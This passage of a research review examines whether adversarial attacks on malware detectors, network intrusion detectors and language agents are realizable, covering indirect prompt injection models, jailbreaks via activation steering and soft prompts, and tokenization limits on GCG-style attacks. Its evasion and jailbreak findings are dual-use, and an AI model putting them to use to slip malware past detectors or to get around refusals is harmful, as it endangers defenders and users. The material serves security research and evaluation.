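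Scano and colleagues tested AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack on Android detectors that needs no knowledge of the model, at every stage. On average, it produced 66 apps from 100 attempts. Of the 50 they ran, 42 had no fatal errors and 28 made the same monitored calls as the originals. With up to 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero got 84% of apps from 2018 past Drebin. Scano and colleagues then corrected for lost behaviour and put the figure at 48%.

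*PhantomCall* ran each original program twice and its modified version once in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, then compared the sequences of system calls. A modified program passed if it differed from its original by less than a threshold, which the researchers set so that 99.5% of the originals differed by less than that between their two runs. Since one threshold covered a group of programs, the test was lenient towards those that normally behave consistently. The researchers also excluded malware that made fewer than 20 calls, because small differences would have weighed too heavily.

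Of the 1,706 evasive files tested, 147 (8.6%) failed: 64 behaved differently and 83 did almost nothing. Many failed for the same reason. Some malware stores data at the end of its own file, in a part that Windows doesn't load into memory, and looks for it at a fixed position. Adding code earlier in the file moves the data, so the malware can no longer find it. A change that is harmless to most programs can therefore disable a particular one, and this is hard to foresee without running the program.

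The table below brings together the results for attacks whose output researchers ran and compared with the original malware.

| Attack | System | Evasive files that kept their behaviour | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (2020) | Android | 8 of 50 | A rival team |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | Android | 28 of 50 | A rival team |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, after two repairs | Android | 32 of 50 | A rival team |
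| Scano and colleagues' attack | Android | 46 of 50 | Its developers |
| *Tarallo* | Windows | 89% | Its developers |
| *PhantomCall* | Windows | 1,559 of 1,706 | Its developers |

The three best results in the table come from the developers of the attacks, and the three worst come from a team presenting a competing attack. This is probably partly because developers choose their own tests and can fix problems that outsiders run into. It is probably also because these developers made behaviour part of their evaluation, while most of the older Android studies checked little more than whether an app would install and start.

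The tests also differ in what they accept. Scano and colleagues checked whether every monitored function of the original appeared in the modified app. *Tarallo* ran both versions five times and required each call common to all runs of the original to appear in at least one run of the modified version. The researchers consider 89% a lower bound, since ordinary variation may explain some of the mismatches. *LLMalMorph* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite malware, counts a variant as functional if its similarity is above 0.96, a cut-off its authors chose after examining samples.

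Multiplying the best success rates in *PhantomCall* by the share of files that kept their behaviour gives between 82% and 91%, depending on the detector and its setting, so most of the danger remains after this rough correction. Broken files therefore change the estimated danger of some attacks much more than others, and applying the same correction to all of them would be misleading.

The PDF attack in Pierazzi and colleagues' comparison, by Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), used a sandbox to check that the altered files were still malicious, so the evasion was real. The attack also revealed that the presence of font objects had strongly influenced the detectors' verdicts, although fonts have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious. A defender could easily remove that weakness, so the success rate was a fair measure of the danger to those detectors as they stood but a poor guide to the danger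 after the fix.

### Older detectors and newer ones

Many studies of Windows malware measure success against EMBER, a 2018 classifier that uses properties such as a file's size, imported functions and byte distribution. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five programs that generate evasive malware on two large collections of real samples. They kept the best modified version of each sample, judged mainly by EMBER's score. Among samples that EMBER had originally detected, the modified versions evaded it in 98.4% of cases in one collection and 92.2% in the other.

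EMBER is no longer a demanding test, however. It recognized only 42.1% of the unmodified samples in the first collection, whereas EMBER2024, its successor with newer training data and more features, recognized 97.6%. The generators rarely got past EMBER2024, and most of the ten leading antivirus products that Košťál and Jureček selected also resisted them well. Some other engines on VirusTotal were easy to fool. Generators trained against EMBER did worse on commercial products than those trained against something else. AMG, one of the generators trained against EMBER, evaded it 53.8% of the time in its developers' tests but evaded commercial products only 2.3% of the time on average.

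Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their files still worked. They did look for corrupted output, and found that one generator had returned the same file for different inputs 2,475 times and its input unchanged 502 times. They replaced or discarded these files. A test based only on the detector's score could easily miss such errors, because a useless file can also receive a low score.

Results against Drebin have held up better. On apps from 2020 to 2022, Scano and colleagues' attack evaded it 96% of the time with at most 40 queries, or about 88% after correction for lost behaviour. AdvDroidZero succeeded 31% of the time on the same apps, or 18% after correction, so how vulnerable a detector appears depends heavily on the attack. Commercial products are also vulnerable to some extent. On average, 27% of VirusTotal engines flagged an app before Scano and colleagues modified it, and 13%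 did afterwards. Re-signing the app with a different certificate, without changing its code, had already reduced the share to 22%.

Newer training data does not guarantee safety on Windows either. One of *PhantomCall*'s targets was SAFE+GNN, which classifies a program by the pattern of calls between its functions and which the researchers had trained on malware from 2024. Their attack evaded the detector 97.4% of the time when the detector was set to allow 0.1% false alarms, and 85.0% of the time at 1%.

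They also tried SRL, an older feature-space attack, on SAFE+GNN. It succeeded 0.1% of the time at the first setting and never at the second. A tester who relied on SRL would have concluded that SAFE+GNN was practically immune. SRL can only add instructions to existing blocks of code, which leaves the pattern of calls between functions unchanged. Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem is no reassurance here, because the test left out changes that a real attacker could make. MalGuise modifies real files but also leaves that pattern unchanged, and its success rate stayed below 2%. A test on working programs would therefore have been just as misleading if it had left out the one kind of change that matters against this detector.

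## What can an attacker of a network detector control?

An attacker controls all of a malicious program but only one side of a network connection. The victim's machine produces the other side, and detectors usually compute their features from both. An attacker may therefore know which feature values would evade a detector and still be unable to produce them.

### From packets to flow records

The first network detectors inspected the contents of packets. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that many newer detectors analyse flow records instead, because inspecting contents takes a lot of computing power and doesn't work on encrypted traffic. Software makes a flow record by grouping packets that share the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol, then computing statistics for the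 group. The software in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also cuts each flow into two-second windows and computes five numbers per window: the packet count, the byte count, the time the packets span, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. Other tools compute more than 80 features, many of them separately for each direction.

Suppose an attacker's machine sends six packets totaling 600 bytes, and the victim's machine replies with four packets totaling 5,400 bytes. The exchange takes two seconds. The record shows 600 bytes sent, 5,400 bytes received and a rate of 3,000 bytes per second. The attacker can increase the bytes sent by padding the outgoing packets, but can't set the bytes received, because the victim's software determines the reply. The rate depends on both sides. The attacker could halve it by spreading the same exchange over four seconds, but this would also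 double the average gap between packets, from about 0.22 to 0.44 seconds. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that stretching a flow like this means changing the malware itself, for example so that it waits between messages.

### Five kinds of power over a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues use "power" to mean what an attacker knows about a detector and can do to it. They distinguish five elements of it and judge how realistic each is for an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay undetected.

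| Element | What it would give the attacker | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading it helps to build a copy of the detector; writing to it allows poisoning | Unlikely, especially if an outside vendor trains the detector |
| Feature set | Knowledge of which traffic properties to alter | Partial knowledge is realistic because detectors use similar features; full knowledge is hard to get |
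| Detection model | The ability to calculate which inputs evade it | Unlikely, because few machines and people have access |
| Oracle | The detector's verdict on test inputs | Difficult, and usually limited to a few uncertain answers |
| Manipulation depth | Changes to the traffic itself or to the feature values | Changing traffic is realistic; changing feature values requires control of the detector's own software |

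Many black-box attacks depend on an oracle that shows the attacker the detector's output, but a network detector sends its alerts to an administrator, not the attacker. Each test input is also suspicious traffic that may set off other alarms, so a careful attacker has to send few of them, possibly over days or weeks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways to get feedback. The attacker can observe which connections an automatic blocking system cuts off, break into the detector's logs, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it. Experiments on a purchased copy may mislead, because the target organization may have configured the product differently.

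In their view, the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, can guess some of the features, and has neither feedback nor access to the training data. Few studies had tested such an attacker, and only 3 of the 23 entries in their survey dated 2019 or earlier changed traffic at all. The feasibility ratings rest on how organizations typically deploy detectors rather than on records of actual attacks, but the point about manipulation depth is hard to dispute, because an attacker who can overwrite feature values inside the detector has already taken it over and doesn't need a subtle attack.

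*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a similar list of five factors, but replaces the factor "knowledge of the features" with a requirement that changes preserve the real correlations between features. Apruzzese and colleagues treat this requirement as a separate check. They say that researchers who simulate an attack on feature vectors should verify that the values are consistent with each other and that none is impossible, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes.

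### Direct control, indirect control and no control

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, applies the idea of control to individual features and sorts them into three classes:

- Directly controllable features depend only on what the attacker's machine does, such as the number of bytes it sends.
- Indirectly controllable features are aggregates that the attacker can influence through sustained behaviour, such as the rate of connections to a service.
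- Uncontrollable features depend on the other machine, the network or the monitoring system, such as the number of bytes in the reply or the round-trip time.

The attack may then change only features in the first class. After scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, and with ε as the largest permitted change, the constraints are:

- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each directly controllable feature
- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other feature

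This lets the attacker change 20 of the 41 features in NSL-KDD, a dataset built from 1999 traffic, and 25 of the 82 in HIKARI-2021. The constraints are too loose because they let the attacker change each of these features independently. They are also too strict because they hold the indirect features constant, although a real attacker can influence them. For example, sending more packets may well provoke more replies. If an attack fails under these constraints, a real attack that also shifts the indirect features might still succeed.

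Researchers also disagree about which features belong in which class. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* lets the attacker change overall rates and the gaps between packets, whereas Li counts them as indirect. Li lets the attacker set TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, on outgoing packets, but the other paper holds them constant because the operating system's networking software sets them. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the attacker can replace that software. Li acknowledges that classifying features requires judgement and that some, such as duration, may belong in different classes on different networks.

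### Learning which records are possible

Controllability concerns one feature at a time, but some combinations of feature values are impossible no matter who controls them. For example, a flow that uses the UDP protocol can't have TCP flags. Researchers call rules like this domain constraints. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues learned them from data instead of writing them by hand in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021). Their algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a real record breaks.

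Suppose the data contains SSH (remote login) only over TCP, NTP (clock setting) only over UDP, and DNS (address lookup) over both. The surviving rules amount to two:

- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together these rules exclude SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. The algorithm can't distinguish an impossible combination from one that merely never occurred in the data, so Sheatsley and colleagues kept only the most general kind of rule, which gives the attacker the most freedom. They learned 5,330 rules from NSL-KDD, which they had reduced to 11 features, and 1,995 from a dataset of phishing pages. When they learned the rules from the NSL-KDD training data alone, 1.7% of the records in the test data broke them, so the rules fitted new traffic fairly well.

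They then attacked neural networks with projected gradient descent, a standard method that follows the gradient in small steps. Up to 82% of the altered vectors broke at least one rule, and on both datasets at least 60% did once the attack had run for more than ten steps. They used a solver to try to repair the vectors by changing up to a fifth of their features. Enforcing the rules this way raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

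That figure comes from the phishing pages, not from network traffic. It also depends on the researchers' decision to score a vector as correctly classified if the solver couldn't repair it, which happened with about 40% of the phishing vectors. An impossible vector is no threat, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can look for another one. Sheatsley and colleagues' own attack, which changes the single most influential feature at each step, followed the rules much more often. After ten steps, at most 10% of its vectors broke a rule, and the solver could repair nearly all of them.

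A year earlier, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, had concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. Their algorithm enforced the constraints while it searched for adversarial examples. If it switched a record to a service that runs only over TCP, it also switched the protocol to TCP and cleared any values that a TCP flow can't have. More than 95% of the altered records fooled the models, about as many as in their tests on images. Even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attempts succeeded.

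The two results conflict less than their conclusions do. The 2021 gain in accuracy came from applying the constraints only at the end of the attack, whereas the 2020 attack satisfied them throughout. Constraints can ruin an attack designed for images and still leave many options for one designed for network records.

Neither study shows that the altered records correspond to working attacks. In one of the 2020 experiments, the algorithm very often switched the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because nearly all IRC records in the dataset were harmless. The resulting record may obey every protocol rule, but an attack on a file server usually won't work against a chat service. Ennaji and colleagues complain that the 2020 paper leaves unclear how the constraints were enforced and the results validated. The 2021 study tried to preserve the purpose of each attack by keeping every feature within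 the range observed for that type of attack. This is a reasonable substitute when the original packets are missing, but it can't show that the altered attack would still do its damage.

### What happens when the traffic goes through a file

A simple way to test an altered record is to turn it back into packets, save them and extract the features again. In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti did this in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* and found that the attack largely stopped working.

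PANDA, a 2024 attack framework, is designed to avoid the usual problem that feature extraction has no inverse. It turns 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet and one column per bit. The first 32 columns encode the time since the previous packet, and the rest encode addresses, port numbers and packet length. Each row can be decoded back into a packet, so an attack can use gradients on the image as it would on a photograph. PANDA changes only the 32 timing columns, so the packets keep their contents and destinations.

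The target was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reproduce normal traffic. The detector treats traffic as suspicious if the autoencoder reproduces it badly, which gives a high reconstruction error. The attack clearly shifted this error while the altered images stayed in memory. But after Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the packets to a file and read them back, the error returned to nearly its original value.

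They attribute this to two properties of the file. It stores times in whole microseconds, so a calculated gap of 250.4 microseconds becomes 250. Timestamps must also move forward, which rules out any gap that would place a packet before the previous one. The design of the attack suggests another cause. Each timing column contains a 0 or a 1, and the attack shifts that value by 0.5, which can leave it halfway between the two. A neural network can process such a value, but it can't be written into a timestamp.

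The evidence covers only one family of attacks, and Bunzel and Siwakoti show the effect in a graph without giving a percentage. They expect that future attacks may survive the conversion. The microsecond rounding happens in the file, so live traffic would not lose exactly the same information, although varying network delays would also disturb precise timing. An invertible feature mapping doesn't make every altered vector realizable, because the inverse works only for vectors that represent valid packets. Tokenizing text can cause a comparable loss of information.

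The conversion also affects how to read the paper's results on defence. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors for PANDA's changes. They tested the first on images in memory, which include values that no packet could carry, and it caught 99.7% of the altered samples. They tested the second on packets read back from files, and it caught 98.6%. The timing changes therefore left recognizable traces even after losing most of their effect on the original detector. An attacker who sent this traffic could fail to hide the malicious activity and also make it look stranger.

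### Language models as traffic classifiers

Researchers have also begun to use language models to classify network traffic. In Li's July 2026 study, software turns each flow record into a short text with details including the protocol, duration and bytes in each direction, then prompts the model to choose a category, such as normal traffic or denial of service. Li tested seven models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets that span 1999 to 2022. In 27 of the 35 pairings of model and dataset, the model classified unaltered traffic well enough for the pairing to count as valid.

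The attacker in the study never queries the target. Li trained a substitute model on public data using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and calculated changes to the directly controllable features that would fool the substitute. Li then tested the same altered records on the language models and two conventional detectors: LightGBM, which also combines decision trees, and a small neural network. The table gives the average success rates of the gradient-based attack.

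| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The language models did much worse than LightGBM on RT-IoT2022, somewhat worse on CIC-IDS-2018 and better on HIKARI-2021. Li considers the results on the other two datasets comparable. Li warns against concluding from the neural network's much better results that it is the safest choice, because attacks calculated on decision trees transfer poorly to it. An attacker with a better-matched substitute model might do more damage. Averaging the results of the two conventional detectors would make the language models look worse on all five datasets, mainly because of this poor transfer.

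These success rates count every case where an attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They include harmless traffic labeled malicious, one type of attack mistaken for another, and answers that match none of the categories, so they do not measure how much malicious traffic gets through. For malicious traffic alone, the average rate for language models ranged from 39% to 78%, but this still includes confusion between types of attack.

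Much of the weakness on the RT-IoT2022 dataset seems to be a general sensitivity to altered numbers. Li compared calculated changes with random ones of the same size on one model, LLaMA3-8B. The calculated changes succeeded 60.7% of the time and the random ones 45.2%. When Li presented the same records in a different text format, random changes did at least as well as calculated ones.

The altered records can also contain values that no traffic could produce, such as a fractional number of packets. When Li rounded the values to whole numbers on NSL-KDD, the success rate showed no measurable difference for the smallest changes, but it fell by 22% to 26% for changes of 15% or more of a feature's range. As with the packet file, some of the attack's success depended on precision that the attacker doesn't have.

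Deliberate rounding, a form of preprocessing, protected LightGBM better than it protected language models. On RT-IoT2022, it cut the attack success rate by 60% against LightGBM at one setting, but by only 6.8% against a language model. On HIKARI-2021, it raised the attack success rate against another language model by 14%. Li tested rounding on only two language models, so the comparison is preliminary, but it suggests that a defence developed for numerical inputs may not carry over once software turns the numbers into text.

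Li reports that none of the altered records violated the controllability constraints, which is guaranteed because the program changes only controllable features. Li acknowledges that this restriction is necessary but not sufficient to produce traffic that someone could replay on a network. The method doesn't require whole numbers, preserve relations between features or check that the attack still works.

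### How researchers write the constraints now

Two later papers from 2026 added some of the missing rules. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, September 2026) added a correction step after each change. This step keeps values within the observed range, restores whole numbers and categories, and recalculates totals, averages and rates that depend on the altered features. The recalculated features can change by more than the permitted amount, as side-effect features can in malware. Li describes the result as consistent at the level of the table and states that it doesn't certify that matching packets exist.

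In November, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* measured the effect of such corrections. The paper checked eight identities that hold for every unaltered flow, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. On average, each identity failed in between 74% and 93% of the altered records. Sheatsley and colleagues found a similar share in 2021, but here enforcing the identities after every step did not systematically weaken the attacks. At the largest permitted change, which could multiply a typical feature by about five, one neural network detected 18.7% of altered attacks without the corrections and 20.7% with them. For a random forest, another method based on decision trees, the figures were 99.8% and 99.7%.

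A high share of impossible records therefore doesn't show that an attack is harmless. The search may find a consistent record that works just as well, especially if it applies the rules while it runs. To predict a constraint's effect, a tester has to know whether it blocks the changes that the attack relies on, and can't learn this by counting violations.

The same paper used an exact solver to look for changes that would get past the random forest. The solver worked with a smaller limit, which allowed a typical feature to roughly double. For at least 99.8% of the attack flows it examined, it proved that no permitted change would evade detection. By Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem, this also rules out real attacks on those flows within the same limits. An attack that provokes different replies from the victim falls outside those limits, because the test holds the reply features constant.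 The paper suggests that the random forest may resist so well because it relies heavily on features that the attacker can't change, but it doesn't test this explanation.

Li's September paper turns that idea into a deliberate defence by giving the detector only features that the attacker can't reach. Some features change indirectly when the attacker changes others, as total bytes does when the attacker sends more. Li therefore changed the directly controllable features, observed which others moved, and removed both groups. In 180 attempts against three language models on RT-IoT2022, the attack never changed the remaining input. Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. The protection also depends on sorting the features correctly. If a reply changes in response to the attacker's packets, the attacker can reach a feature that was classed as unreachable.

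Both of Li's studies and the November paper test only feature vectors, as Sheatsley and colleagues did in 2020 and 2021. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, from October, instead changes the timestamps of individual packets in recorded traffic, reassigns the packets to windows and recalculates all the features, so the relations between the features follow from the packets. The attacker controls only when it sends its own packets. It has no access to the model or its training data and never sees a verdict, so it is close to the attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic.

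With so little control, the attacker's success depended heavily on the traffic. At the largest permitted shift, the attack succeeded up to 96.3% of the time on one dataset's distributed denial-of-service traffic, which consisted of slow connections spread over many windows. It almost never succeeded on the corresponding category in the other dataset. Part of the success came from windows that the attack had emptied of packets, since an empty window produces no record for the detector to classify. The paper also tested a weaker attacker who can delay packets but can't send them early, such as a compromised device that only forwards traffic.

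## What do these conditions become when the target reads text?

One of the eleven attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compared targeted text classifiers, and it looks easier than the attacks on software. The attacker could change characters or words, and preserved the meaning by using lookalike characters and similar words. Making few edits helped keep the text plausible, and a user study tested plausibility. The attack had no side effects, and its designers had not explicitly considered preprocessing.

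A text classifier receives a whole document from the attacker and returns a label, whereas an agent receives a mixture of texts from different people and returns actions. No published work appears to apply the four conditions to agents, so the translation below is an interpretation that combines the original definitions with recent formal models of agents.

### Translating the conditions

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the model's input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments, such as web pages, tool outputs and memory contents. In an indirect injection, the attacker controls only one data segment, which is the object z. The feature mapping then runs through context assembly, the tokenizer and the embeddings:

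φ(z) = embed(tokenize(assemble(z, c)))

Here c stands for everything in the context that other people wrote, which the attacker usually can't see. The same web page can therefore produce different inputs for two users, or for one user on different days.

| Term | Malware detector | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The program | The content that an outsider can write, such as a web page or an email |
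| Feature mapping | Extraction of features from the file | Context assembly, tokenizer and embeddings |
| Available transformations | Changes that leave a valid program | Text that the attacker can place where the agent will read it |
| Preserved semantics | The program still does its malicious work | The agent carries out the attacker's action |
| Plausibility | An analyst would take the program for an ordinary one | Whoever inspects the content, a person or a filter, would take it for ordinary content |
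| Robustness to preprocessing | The attack survives removal of unused code | The attack survives extraction, filtering, shortening and summarizing |
| Side-effect features | Features that come with imported code | Tokens that change because of the neighbouring text |

The largest difference is in the semantics. Malware must keep its own function, and once it gets past the detector, the computer runs its instructions as written. Planted text does nothing until an agent acts on it. Under the model proposed in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), an injection that arrives intact still fails unless the language model follows it and, as a result, the agent makes a tool call outside its plan or uses a corrupted value.

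Researchers can test malware for evasion and for function separately, because the detector reads the file and another machine runs it. In an agent, the same language model reads the planted text and decides what to do. Researchers can't check that an injection "still works" without the model it targets, so the semantics condition merges with the attacker's objective. If the operator adds a separate injection filter, the attacker's problem becomes more like a malware author's, because the text has to get past the filter and still influence the model.

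Success is also probabilistic, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define the attacker's aim as maximizing the probability that a response meets the attacker's objective. According to the vendor documents they summarize, the system prompt and the user's message should have authority over the model, while web pages, tool outputs and automatically saved memories should have none. An injection works by getting the model to follow text planted in these sources despite that ranking.

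Whether a text is an attack at all can depend on the context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. A request to delete a particular file may be routine if the user asked for a cleanup and an attack if it comes from a stranger's document. In their model, the agent draws each action from a probability distribution:

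aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M is the agent's memory. An outside attacker may be able to write one result in Tr or one entry in M, and has to influence the action through that text.

A model can obey a planted instruction without causing harm. In Dongol's example, an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, so an attacker who plants an instruction to send the calendar learns nothing that requesting a meeting wouldn't have revealed. The attacker does gain something new if the assistant also holds a password-reset code and the planted text gets it to include the code. A runtime monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call, may also block the action after the model has obeyed. Dongol's proofs cover agents that fix their plan before reading any outside content, but not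 agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in the common loop that Tirmazi and colleagues reconstructed.

### Vectors that match no text

A vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, each with one embedding, so the possible embeddings are isolated points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An embedding-space attack treats that space as continuous and follows the gradient to a vector that has the desired effect. That vector almost never matches a token's embedding.

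The attacker could try to round each vector to the nearest token. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the word "good" at (0, 0) and "fine" at (1, 0). If the attack changes "good" to (0.4, 0.3), the nearest token is still "good", so rounding restores the original text. If the attack produces (0.6, 0.3), the nearest token is "fine", so the vector moves further than planned in the first dimension and not at all in the second. Rounding is a form of the projection that Pierazzi and colleagues describe, and the difference between the intended vector and the token's vector is a side effect. The text attack in their comparison avoided this because it changed characters and words directly.

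*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) shifted the input embeddings of several tasks by measurable amounts, but when it looked up the nearest token to each altered vector, no token had changed. Larger shifts can reach another token, but *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes that the replacement tends to have a different meaning, because the nearest legible token may be far away.

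A language model's mapping from prompts to hidden states, the vectors it computes in its inner layers, loses less information than Drebin's mapping does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that two different prompts almost never produce the same state, so in principle someone who has the state can recover the prompt. But this works only for states that came from a prompt, just as PANDA's images could be decoded only if they represented valid packets.

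Activation steering, a popular white-box method, adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. Adding or removing the right vector can, for example, stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions about the model, almost surely no prompt can produce a given steered state. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the states they produce are isolated points, and a shift from one point has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. Even if someone chose the vector to force a match at one token, the states would almost surely diverge at the next.

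They also tested this on three small models with up to about a billion parameters. One algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary until the resulting state matches, then moves on to the next position. It recovered every prompt from unaltered states, but for steered states it always failed at the first token. When the researchers instead picked the tokens whose states were nearest, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it does without steering. The algorithm only searches for prompts of the same length as the original, so they also tried long prompts full of examples. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, but its states moved further from the steered ones.

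That last result limits what we can conclude about safety from the theorem. An attacker needs only to get the behaviour, not to reproduce a state exactly, and a prompt may produce that behaviour through different internal states. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed how close a prompt could come to a steered state. They also compared steering with a simple black-box attack on 572 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, the black-box attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering 99.0%. On a version of the same model trained to resist attacks on its hidden states, the rates were 0% and 91.0%. The success rate of steering was therefore a good guide to that of the black-box attack on the first model but a very poor one on the second.

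Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem carries over. Any text that works has embeddings, so if no embeddings work, no text does either. But unrestricted embedding-space attacks nearly always work. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) placed optimized vectors of unlimited size after harmful requests. When they optimized separately for each request, they succeeded on 100% of requests for every model and setting except one, where the rate was 99.4%. They counted a request as a success if any attempt during the search avoided a list of refusal phrases. By a stricter count, based on the first response that began as intended, one of the rates was 68.5%. Under either count, embedding-space attacks work on so many models that the theorem can rarely rule out a text attack.

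### Who can supply vectors or tokens directly

These attacks need no text when the attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Schwinn and colleagues point out that such an attacker could misuse the model, for instance to spread dangerous information. In experiments, they also recovered facts that developers had tried to make a model forget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* describes embedding-space attacks as far more powerful than attacks limited to tokens, but notes that the vectors can't be reused directly on another model because each model has its own embedding space.

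Some servers also accept embedding vectors from remote callers. vLLM, which is software for running language models, lets callers insert embeddings into a chat message if the operator enables the option, according to its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. The page warns operators to enable it only for trusted users, since input of the wrong shape may crash the software. Token sequences are sometimes easier to submit. According to OpenAI's documentation, its Completions interface takes a prompt as a string or an array of tokens, so callers can presumably submit sequences that no text would produce.

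None of this helps a stranger who wants to hijack somebody else's agent. Attackers in laboratory tests usually have access to a model's internals and can also send it vectors. A stranger can download the same open-weight model and use it to calculate an attack, but still has to deliver that attack as text.

### Token sequences that match no text

Working with tokens instead of vectors avoids the rounding problem but leaves a smaller one, because some token sequences can't be produced by any text. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, [a], [b] and [ab], and the tokenizer always joins "a" and "b" when they are adjacent. The sequence [a][b] decodes to "ab", but the tokenizer encodes "ab" as [ab]. An attacker who can only submit text therefore can't use an attack that depends on [a][b].

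The test for a reachable token sequence t is simple:

tokenize(decode(t)) = t

Of the nine possible sequences of two tokens in this vocabulary, eight pass and only [a][b] fails. Longer sequences fail more often because they have more places where [a] can come directly before [b]. With ten tokens, 17,711 of 59,049 sequences pass, or about 30%. A random search over long sequences would spend most of its time on candidates that nobody could type.

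Real vocabularies have many such cases. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) gives the example of "tokenization", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "token" and "ization". The split into "token", "iza" and "tion" spells the same word, but the tokenizer doesn't produce it. The paper calls the first split canonical and the second noncanonical, and finds that noncanonical splits keep the meaning of the text. A model can therefore process sequences that its tokenizer would never produce. Real vocabularies also contain single tokens that no text produces. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an earlier test for these checked each token without its context.

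Context matters because tokens can merge across the border between two pieces of text. In the toy vocabulary, [b][b] passes the test by itself. If the agent places it directly after a text that ends in "a", the combined string contains "abb", which becomes [ab][b]. The attacker's first "b" is now part of a token that includes someone else's letter. An attacker who doesn't know the neighbouring text can't always predict this.

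The problem also arises when models write text. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarks for generated text, cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B. Fewer than 0.3% of generated tokens were typically inconsistent with the tokenizer's output, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one such token. If the errors were independent, a rate of about 0.2% per token would explain the 33.6% figure.

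*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing how well language models withstand attacks, measured how often unreachable sequences affect attack research. It examined 750,000 candidates from 3,000 runs of GCG, a white-box attack that searches over tokens. Existing filters tokenized the attacker's part separately and rejected 54.7% of the candidates, while the new filter tokenized the whole conversation and rejected 56.4%. The difference, about 2% of all candidates, affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the existing filters were unreachable.

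The average difference is small, and the older filters had already caught most of the problem. Fixing tokenization more broadly had a larger effect, raising measured attack success by up to 28% on some models. That figure also includes corrections to spaces and end-of-turn markers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reachability filter.

Stricter handling of tokens raises the success rate, whereas stricter checks on malware usually lowered it. The likely reason is that faulty tokenization can cause two opposite errors. A study may count an attack that no text can deliver, which overstates the danger. Or it may optimize one token sequence and test the model on another, which understates the danger because a good attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The second error can be very large. In an experiment from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen,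 Wei and colleagues, 2025), success fell from 88.0% to 9.3% when the tokens used in the search didn't have to match those the model received.

Reachability limits only attackers who compute their attacks directly in tokens. An attacker who writes an instruction in plain English satisfies it automatically, because every string has a tokenization. Wang and colleagues found that research on prompt injection has moved from white-box attacks on bare language models towards black-box attacks on agents, so reachability is probably a minor concern for many of the newer attacks.

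### Whether altered text keeps its meaning

Before language agents, most research on adversarial text was about classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. An attack replaced a few words and succeeded if the label changed while the meaning stayed the same. Researchers mostly used automatic similarity measures to check the meaning. When they asked people to check instead, many of the successes turned out to be doubtful.

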